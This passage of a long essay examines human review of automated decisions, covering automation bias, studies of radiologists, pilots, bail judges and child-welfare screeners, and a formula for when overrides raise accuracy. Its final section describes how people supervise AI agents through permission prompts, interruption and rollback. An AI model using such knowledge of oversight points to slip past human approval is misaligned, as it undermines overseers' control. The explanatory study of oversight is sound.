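The gaps overstate the damage done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions can also raise accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, also points out that the system was simulated. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a product they know.

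### Six mechanisms

At least six different things can go wrong when a reviewer examines a case but misses the machine's error, and they leave different evidence. People often use "automation bias" for any such failure.

| Mechanism | What the reviewer does differently | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relies on the output in place of finding or weighing the evidence | She judges a case correctly, sees a wrong output and changes her answer |
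| Complacency under load | Checks less while another task competes for her attention | She catches more errors once the other task is gone |
| Failing attention to rare errors | Stops searching sooner because she seldom finds anything | She catches a larger share of errors when there are more of them |
| Anchoring | Weighs the evidence but stays too close to the first number she saw | Reviewers who start from different numbers reach different answers on the same case |
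| Loss of skill | Searches as before but no longer recognises the error | Her results on cases without the machine get worse over the years |
| Too little information | Sees nothing that contradicts the output | An expert with the same screen and unlimited time misses the error too |

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, the claims reviewer never opens the nurse's note that contradicts the software, while in the strong form she reads the note and defers to the software anyway. Putting the note at the top of her screen might prevent the weak form but would do little for the strong one. A log of the documents she opened would help to tell the two apart.

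The test in the table comes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, as described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists. The test counts only cases where a person was right before the machine gave its answer and wrong afterwards, which excludes cases the person would have got wrong alone.

Complacency depends on what else the person has to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found it when manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. But a lighter load may not remove automation bias, because Jovchevski and colleagues cite later research that found it in people with only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity.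 They also argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload from an employer are not automation bias, which would cover the errors of the claims reviewer given 4.8 minutes for a fifteen-minute file.

Rare errors are harder to find, even when the reviewer has nothing else to do. About 0.4 per cent of women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, and Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that readers miss a larger share of cancers as they become rarer. The same may happen when an insurer improves its software. Suppose the old software makes 10 wrong denials a day and the claims reviewer catches 8. The new software makes only one a day, and because she so seldom finds one, she catches only 30 per cent of them. Patients are still better off, because an average of 0.7 wrong denials a day get through instead of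 2, even though she catches a smaller share.

Anchoring is easy to mistake for independent judgement. Zillow's analyst might price the house beside the motorway at $380,000 if she hadn't seen the algorithm's estimate of $400,000. If she sees that estimate first, she may settle on $390,000. The log would then show that she examined the house and overrode the algorithm in the right direction, even though she corrected only half the error.

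Reviewers lose skill too slowly for an afternoon's experiment to detect it. The loss can look like failing attention, since in both cases a once reliable reviewer starts missing errors. A test without the machine, containing plenty of errors, would distinguish the two, because a bored reviewer should do well on it and one who has lost the skill should not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reasons that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to keep in practice are probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time.

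Even an alert, skilled and sceptical reviewer may have no grounds to disagree if they have too little information. For example, a Cigna medical director who sees only a procedure code and a diagnosis code can't discover that the patient has had bone pain for months.

### Trials with current medical AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, conducted in 2024 and 2025, of ten readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, while a device tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader detected 71 per cent of these cancers (about ten) without the AI and 39 per cent (five or six) with it.

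These were errors of omission, and the absence of a warning on the screen seems to have reassured the readers. They also moved their gaze to new points slightly less often on those images (0.44 times a second, down from 0.47), which the researchers interpret as a less thorough search.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. On 14 mammograms where the AI had marked a cancer that wasn't there, the median reader correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and 21 per cent without it. The readers may have found its false alarms easy to dismiss. But a greater reluctance to call anything suspicious in the second round could also have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The design can't rule this out because everyone read without the AI first. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports eye-tracking results that count somewhat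 against a general reluctance, since the readers' search changed only on images where the AI was wrong.

Doctors also follow faulty advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

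Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given sound ones scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over six cases, and the recommendations contained errors in only three of them. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The physicians did not have to use the tool, but about 70 per cent of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

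The effect has therefore persisted from simple cockpit prompts to chatbots that write fluent medical advice. Better models have since replaced ChatGPT-4o, which this trial used, but the result does not depend on how often that model makes errors on its own, because the researchers wrote the errors. Newer models make fewer errors, which should reduce total harm, but if Wolfe's finding applies here too, doctors will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

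Some people may also leave an error alone because fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. This supports the concern that reviewers will override fewer decisions if they must write a report each time.

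### Do professionals with something at stake do better?

Skitka's subjects were students working for course credit. They had never flown an aircraft, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Trained people who are responsible for others' lives may not behave the same way.

Aviation Today describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators that would confirm a real fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

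In an earlier simulation, from 1992, a checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of pilots did so when the checklist was automated, compared with 25 per cent when they used a traditional one. The pilots' training did not reliably prevent the mistake, with or without automation.

Experience gives reviewers some protection, but not reliably. The most experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Mosier's team found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

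In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more inclined to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. A reviewer whose employer asks what she checked may therefore give a false answer that she believes is true.

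A simulation can't fully reproduce the fear of killing someone, so the best evidence against the objection comes from ordinary medical care. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of ECGs that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians treating real patients, with every reason to be careful, accepted the mistaken reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the error led to unnecessary heart drugs or blood thinners. They still caught a much larger share of the errors than the radiologists in the laboratory did.

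The effect has the same direction in professionals, but its size in an experiment is a poor guide to its size at work. Experimenters include far more machine errors than a hospital would tolerate, and they choose plausible ones. Because they concentrate on the machine's failures, they also learn little about its benefits. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of 150 mammography examinations, radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better with AI than without it.

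### When an explanation helps

Explanations from the machine may help a reviewer catch more errors, but experiments have found that they can also increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws, summarises earlier research with people, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

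Suppose the claims software proposes to end a patient's nursing-home care. If the explanation is that his last infusion was on 3 May, the reviewer can check the date in the medication chart. But if it is that similar patients stayed 17 days, she would need a database of those patients to check it. Without one, the explanation gives her a reason to agree but doesn't help her find out whether the proposal is wrong.

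In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI support or a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's diagnosis | Gain over radiologists without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
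| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

In the last column, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. This is little support for the researchers' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists who saw the reasoning did better partly because they received better advice, as GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The benefit of the reasoning remained in one analysis that adjusted for this, but it was not significant in another that was limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats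 or wrong in all three.

The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it resembles how doctors are supposed to think. Perhaps it looked as if someone had already considered the alternatives. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 erred on different cases in each format.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent). When they made their own assessment first, they still abandoned a correct assessment in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent). Pesapane's team calls this second error "anchoring-related", although anchoring in the usual sense would have kept the radiologists close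 to their own first answer.

Both rates fell to between 17 and 18 per cent when the radiologists saw heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. This fits the rule about easy checking, because a radiologist can check a heatmap quickly by looking at the place it marks. But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

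A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the output is wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a confidence score and a traffic light for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

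The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The scores were averages from three other language models, which could rate a recommendation poorly even if ChatGPT had stated it with complete confidence. If a system gives its wrong answers confidence scores as high as its right ones, showing its own scores will only make people agree with it more. Even with a good traffic light, physicians who learn to search hard when it is red may search less when it is green, as the screening readers did when the AI marked nothing.

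### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid or override it even though it performs better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues treat it as the opposite of automation bias, since both are failures to match trust to the system's reliability. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to stop using a helpful system.

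Suppose the claims software decides 90 of 100 cases correctly and the reviewer, working alone, decides 80 correctly. She discovers that the software has refused cancer treatment to a child, and is so shocked that she ignores its output for the rest of the week and decides every case herself. She makes 20 mistakes per 100 cases, while the software would have made 10. Her manager may think she is the most conscientious person in the office, because she reads every file and overrides often.

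To detect algorithm aversion, the manager could compare her overrides before and after the shocking case. If she has learned to recognise the kind of mistake the software made, she will override more of its wrong outputs but not more of its right ones. If she has only lost trust in it, she will override more of both. Warnings carry the same risk, since a reviewer who hears only about the software's failures may become less willing to follow it when it is right. Field studies, such as those of judges and child-welfare screeners, can test whether people at work override wrong outputs more than right ones.

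## Does allowing overrides make decisions better?

The better of the two claims reviewers in the earlier comparison caught most of the wrong denials, but she also overturned so many correct ones that she left more mistakes than the software alone. A simple formula shows when overrides make decisions more accurate.

### The accounting

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and a share p of its outputs is wrong. The reviewer overrides a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right and changing a right one always makes it wrong, so accuracy changes by:

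p·h − (1 − p)·f

If 10 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer overrides half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones, she corrects 5 outputs in every 100 and spoils 4.5. Her overrides raise accuracy by half a percentage point. If the supplier then improves the software so that only 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and she overrides at the same rates, she corrects 2.5 in every 100 and spoils 4.75. Her overrides now lower accuracy by 2.25 percentage points.

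A reviewer improves on the system's accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are correct. If the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she breaks even when she overrides wrong outputs at nine times the rate at which she overrides right ones. The required ratio rises to 19 at an error rate of 5 per cent and to 99 at 1 per cent.

The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If leaving a wrong output in place does harm A and spoiling a right one does harm B, the reviewer reduces the total harm when A·p·h is larger than B·(1 − p)·f. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the reviewer in the example does more good than harm if a wrong denial of treatment is more than 1.9 times as bad as a needless payment. At 1 per cent, it has to be more than 9.9 times as bad. A system that advises judges to release some defendants and detain others needs a separate calculation for each kind of advice,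 because wrongly jailing someone and wrongly releasing someone do different harm.

A diagnosis usually has more than two possible answers, so a doctor who overrides a wrong one can still choose another wrong one. In such cases h should count only the overrides that reach the right answer.

### Three reviewers with the same override rate

Organisations often report how many outputs their reviewers change, because the figure is easy to collect. The table shows three reviewers of a system that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

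| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden (h) | Right outputs overridden (f) | Override rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nearly every error | 95% | 0% | 9.5% | +9.5 points |
| The reviewer in the first example | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | +0.5 points |
| Overrides at random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | −7.6 points |

An override rate of 9.5 per cent could therefore result from excellent work or from guessing. A very low rate is a little more informative, because a reviewer who overrides only 1 per cent of outputs can't have raised accuracy by more than one percentage point. But if a regulator responded by demanding more overrides, reviewers could comply by overriding outputs at random.

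Judges can follow an algorithm's advice more often without making better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual habits shortly afterwards. The share of defendants who missed court or got into trouble again changed little.

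### The argument for forbidding overrides

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by clinicians with predictions from simple statistical formulas, and the formulas usually did at least as well. He returned to the subject in 1989 with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, after many more comparisons had pointed the same way. Their work supports an argument against letting people override a formula at all:

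1. On average, formulas predict more accurately than experts.
2. Experts who may override a formula do it too often, so they spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones.
3. Allowing overrides therefore makes decisions less accurate.
4. Organisations should make decisions as accurately as they can, so they should forbid overrides.

The first premise has the best support, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The formula doesn't include the reviewer's accuracy when she works alone, and she may be worse than the software overall but still recognise some of its mistakes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer, and she never changes an answer on which both agree, the two together are more accurate than the algorithm alone exactly when the algorithm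 is wrong in more than half the cases where she insists on her own answer.

So the argument depends on the second premise, which is about how particular people behave in particular jobs. It could be true of judges but false of nurses.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire whom they liked, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a better-rated one was not hired. Across 91,000 hires, the 445 managers made on average 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made.

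The companies wanted people who would stay, because the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first weeks in paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter. But when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above the average, their hires stayed for 6 to 7 per cent less time than the average manager's, even at the same location and with similar applicants.

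Hoffman and colleagues had figures on output per hour for some of the companies, and found no sign that exceptions raised it by any sizeable amount. This suggests that managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers. The link between exceptions and shorter stays also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs. That makes it less likely that managers hired yellow applicants only after green ones had turned them down, though the data do not record refusals.

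Managers who made many exceptions did worse than those who made few, but this comparison does not show that every exception was a mistake. A more direct test covered applicants whom a manager had passed over and who got a job there in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When managers had chosen a red applicant first, the passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and the yellows about 12 per cent longer. Hiring a red applicant ahead of a green or yellow one therefore seems to be a poor choice on average, but the evidence against hiring a yellow applicant ahead of a green one is weak.

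The researchers warn that the result may not apply to more skilled work. These managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Bail judges

Judges are a harder test of the argument because they are experienced professionals whose decisions affect someone's liberty. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases, rejecting 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

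Measuring whether the judges or the algorithm were right is difficult because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released almost everyone. The researchers used the results of these lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if the others had released more people. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look inaccurate just because she was lenient.

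On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

Overall, 15.9 per cent of the defendants whom the judges released missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released every defendant. That estimate is uncertain by a percentage point or two, but it suggests that the judges were not detaining the riskiest people.

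A judge's override rate did not predict how well she performed, and neither did her experience, sex, race or politics, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The better judges seem to have made good use of facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

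The second premise therefore holds for most of these judges but fails for about six. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so their success was not just luck. But even with more than three years of data, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six reliably, which makes it hard to limit overrides to them.

The study measures how accurately judges predicted misconduct before trial, and the law in that city required them to consider only that risk. At sentencing, a judge may also weigh punishment or mercy, so a departure from a risk score is not necessarily a mistake.

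### Child-welfare screeners who noticed the wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, produced the best field evidence on the other side. Since August 2016, staff answering the county's child-welfare hotline have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate. The highest scores trigger a "mandatory" investigation, which staff can decline only with a supervisor's approval. For some time the software miscalculated some inputs, often recording a family's history as zero, and so showed staff wrong scores.

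De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later worked out what the scores should have been. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. Staff could not see the true score, so they must have picked up the risk from the call or the family's records. Of the underrated cases they investigated, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

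The staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. When the software marked a call for mandatory investigation, they overrode it and did not investigate in 34 per cent of cases. The rate was 43 per cent for calls marked by mistake, a real but modest difference.

The study shows that the staff could tell wrong scores from right ones, an ability that experts lack according to the second premise. It does not show that they outperformed a correctly working algorithm, because it compares their choices with what the score should have been, and a correct score can still be a poor guide to a particular child. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff did well because they could look at the original records as well as the score, and because they had learned the job before the tool arrived. Neither advantage is permanent, and someone hired today may never have screened a call without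 a score.

### What the experiments add

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The paper uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages expressed in standard deviations.

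People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that could let the software decide by itself. The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used AI systems for different tasks while keeping their accuracy, the screen and the pool of participants the same.

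| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

Both AI systems made the same share of mistakes, so p is 27 per cent in both rows. The rows differ in whether the participants could recognise those mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This would link the first premise to the second after all, though only as a tendency.

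Studies of generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may contain errors. But the findings agree with those of the earlier collection, which has few papers in common with this one.

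Averages like these don't show how the losses come about. Campagner and colleagues published counts from seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. Those counts are enough to calculate all three parts of the formula.

| | Knee MRI scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnoses that were wrong (p) | 20% | 27% |
| Wrong ones that the doctors corrected (h) | 66% | 42% |
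| Right ones that the doctors rejected (f) | 20% | 5.5% |
| Change from AI alone | −3.0 points | +7.3 points |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught a larger share of the AI's errors but still did worse overall, because they rejected one in five of its correct answers. Campagner and colleagues blame failures like this on a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. That explanation does not fit the knee study well, because in most of the cases where the AI was right and the radiologists were wrong, they had kept their own first answer. They needed to accept the AI's answers more often, which is the opposite of what training about automation bias would teach them.

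People who override too often may be able to learn not to. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 collection, suggests that people work better with AI when they find out how their decisions turned out and also see the AI's explanations. If so, an organisation that forbids overrides because its staff are bad at them may never have given those staff a chance to learn.

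### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to always following a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. You would be right to ignore the formula, because it does not take that decisive fact into account.

In experiments where a person and an AI look at the same image, the person has little chance to know a relevant fact that the AI doesn't, but at work people often do. For example, claims software may predict that a patient can leave the nursing home on Friday, while the nurse knows that his daughter, who was going to look after him, went into hospital yesterday.

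People too often think they know a decisive fact that the software lacks. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the reviewer knows such a fact in one of those 10. If she corrects only that error, wrongly overriding even one of the 90 correct decisions cancels the benefit. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which must have seemed useful but did not predict misconduct well.

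This supports a narrower rule than a ban. An organisation could allow an override only when the reviewer can name a checkable fact that the system lacks and that would clearly change its answer. A vague sense that a patient is different would not be enough. This rule would stop many bad overrides, but also some good ones, since an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is deteriorating before she can say how she knows.

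### When the system breaks

The first premise relies on a formula's past performance, when its inputs were correct and conditions resembled those in its data. Allegheny County's tool may have had a good record, but it still showed wrong scores for months. If overrides had been banned, staff would have had to act on those scores.

The formula can give a rough value for this protection. The reviewer who lowers accuracy by 2.25 points when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong would raise it by 17 points if a fault increased the error rate to 40 per cent and she worked as before. Over a year, her gains during the fault outweigh her losses at other times if the fault lasts more than about six weeks. If it is shorter, she does more harm than good over the year, unless the errors it causes are unusually harmful. She might do better than this, since people find a larger share of errors when errors are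 common. She is also more useful if somebody notices a sudden increase in her overrides and looks for the cause, because the organisation can then repair the software for everyone, including people whose cases she never saw.

### Who benefits from the exceptions

Reviewers can raise overall accuracy and still treat groups unequally. Suppose claims software denies 500 claims from patients whose doctors write detailed notes and 500 from patients whose doctors write brief ones, and 50 denials in each group are wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 errors in the first group but only 10 in the second, because errors are easier to see in a full file. She also wrongly overturns 9 correct denials in each group. Accuracy rises by 3.2 points, but the second group is left with 40 wrong denials, four times as many as the first, although the software had made the same number of errors in both.

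Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, as described by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in detention after the state introduced the scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners' willingness to follow the mandatory flag did not vary with neighbourhood poverty, or differ by race in a way that widened existing gaps.

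Forbidding overrides would remove the inequality that overrides introduce but keep any bias in the algorithm. Among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, about a third of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm did. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so there was no need to choose between accuracy and fairness in that court.

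### Whether people are owed an individual decision

The last step of the argument for a ban holds only if accuracy is what matters. Many people think that a patient or a defendant is entitled to have somebody consider their circumstances, even if a formula would be right more often. The court in *Fox v. Bowen* recognised such a right for nursing-home patients.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that caseworkers and judges need discretion to apply general rules fairly to situations the rules did not foresee. He cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision, and the philosopher Reuben Binns's view that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. But when Green surveyed 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government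 algorithms, he found that they assume people can do the overseeing, which most research contradicts. He fears that such policies make bad algorithms acceptable. He proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use an algorithm.

The claim to individual assessment is strongest where the decision involves a value judgement that past outcomes cannot settle, such as how much risk a family may take in caring for a frail parent at home. It is weaker where the law requires only a prediction, as in bail decisions. Individual assessment does not help a low-risk defendant if the judge considers his case personally and still detains him. Nominal review does not satisfy the claim.

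### When the system is better than the doctor

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who could consult references. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

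The gap is large, though the comparison was hard on the physicians. Park Jeong-min (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, cites TechCrunch's criticism that hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has begun a study with a Boston hospital to test the system on real cases.

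The published scores are not enough to determine whether a physician should be able to override the system. The system gets 17 per cent of cases wrong. A physician who changed 2 per cent of its right diagnoses to wrong ones would still improve on its accuracy if she corrected more than about 10 per cent of its wrong ones. Someone who solves 36 per cent of the cases alone might manage that, but not if she solves only the easier cases, which the system also solves.

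If a later version is wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, the same physician would lower accuracy even if she caught every error, because she would still change 2 per cent of the correct diagnoses to wrong ones. To improve accuracy, she would have to be far more reluctant to intervene, yet errors would be so rare that she would have little practice in recognising them. If the system also questions patients and orders tests itself, she will know fewer facts that it lacks.

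As systems surpass experts, the case for letting people override routine outputs weakens. The case for letting them act on a software fault or a "broken leg" (a decisive fact the system doesn't take into account) weakens much more slowly, because it doesn't depend on people being better at diagnosis than the system. A patient may also have reasons for refusing the best treatment that diagnostic scores don't measure.

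### Why successful appeals are a poor measure of error

All of these calculations need an estimate of p, which people often take from appeals. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials involving nH Predict are reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. The first figure might lead people to conclude that the algorithm is wrong nine times out of ten.

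If both allegations are accurate, then for every 100,000 denials, patients appealed 200 and won 180. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.98 per cent, if every unappealed denial was wrong. The appeals cannot narrow this range because they give no information about the 99,800 denials that patients did not appeal.

As with UMR's emergency-room denials, patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but the sickest may be unable to. Ross and Herman quote an executive at a New York hospital for the dying who said that appeals could last up to two and a half years and that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". An insurer may also reverse a denial because the patient's doctor sent in new documents or because paying was cheaper than arguing. Neither reason proves that the original decision was unreasonable on the evidence then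 available.

Across Medicare Advantage as a whole in 2023, patients and their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of refusals to approve care in advance, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those, according to the health-policy organisation KFF. So insurers reversed at least 9.6 per cent of all the refusals in whole or in part, a far more informative minimum than 0.18 per cent. Most of these refusals had nothing to do with nH Predict, so a high reversal rate is normal in this kind of insurance and is weak evidence about the algorithm itself.

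Trends in appeals are just as ambiguous. Ross and Herman found that appeals against Medicare Advantage denials rose by 58 per cent between 2020 and 2022, to nearly 150,000. Insurers may have denied more care, or patients may have become more willing to appeal. To find out how often denials are wrong, independent clinicians have to read the files for a random sample of them, including denials nobody contested. The same sample would show how many errors the reviewers had caught, and planted test cases can show this too.

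## Approving and stopping the actions of AI agents

A person who uses an AI agent may have to approve every step of a single task, whereas a reviewer at an insurer decides one claim at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published detailed figures on how people supervise Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

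### Where a person can act

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair the login page of a website.

1. The model plans the work: read the code, find the fault, change it, test the result.
2. It requests a tool, such as a command that runs the tests.
3. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and requests the next step. This continues until it finishes, asks a question or the programmer interrupts.

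The model only produces requests. Because a separate program carries them out, that program can also hold one back until a person agrees.

A permission prompt pauses the agent between steps 2 and 3 so that the programmer can approve or refuse the action, which puts her in the loop. If she lets the agent run and interrupts when something looks wrong, she is on the loop. She can also review the work afterwards and roll it back to the earlier version.

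Rolling back an agent's work can still count as an override if it happens before the work affects anyone. If a project keeps every earlier version of its code, and nobody uses the new code until the developer releases it, the release is the point of decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for letting the agent edit project files without asking. Checking the agent's sent folder is not an override, because an email takes effect when the agent sends it.

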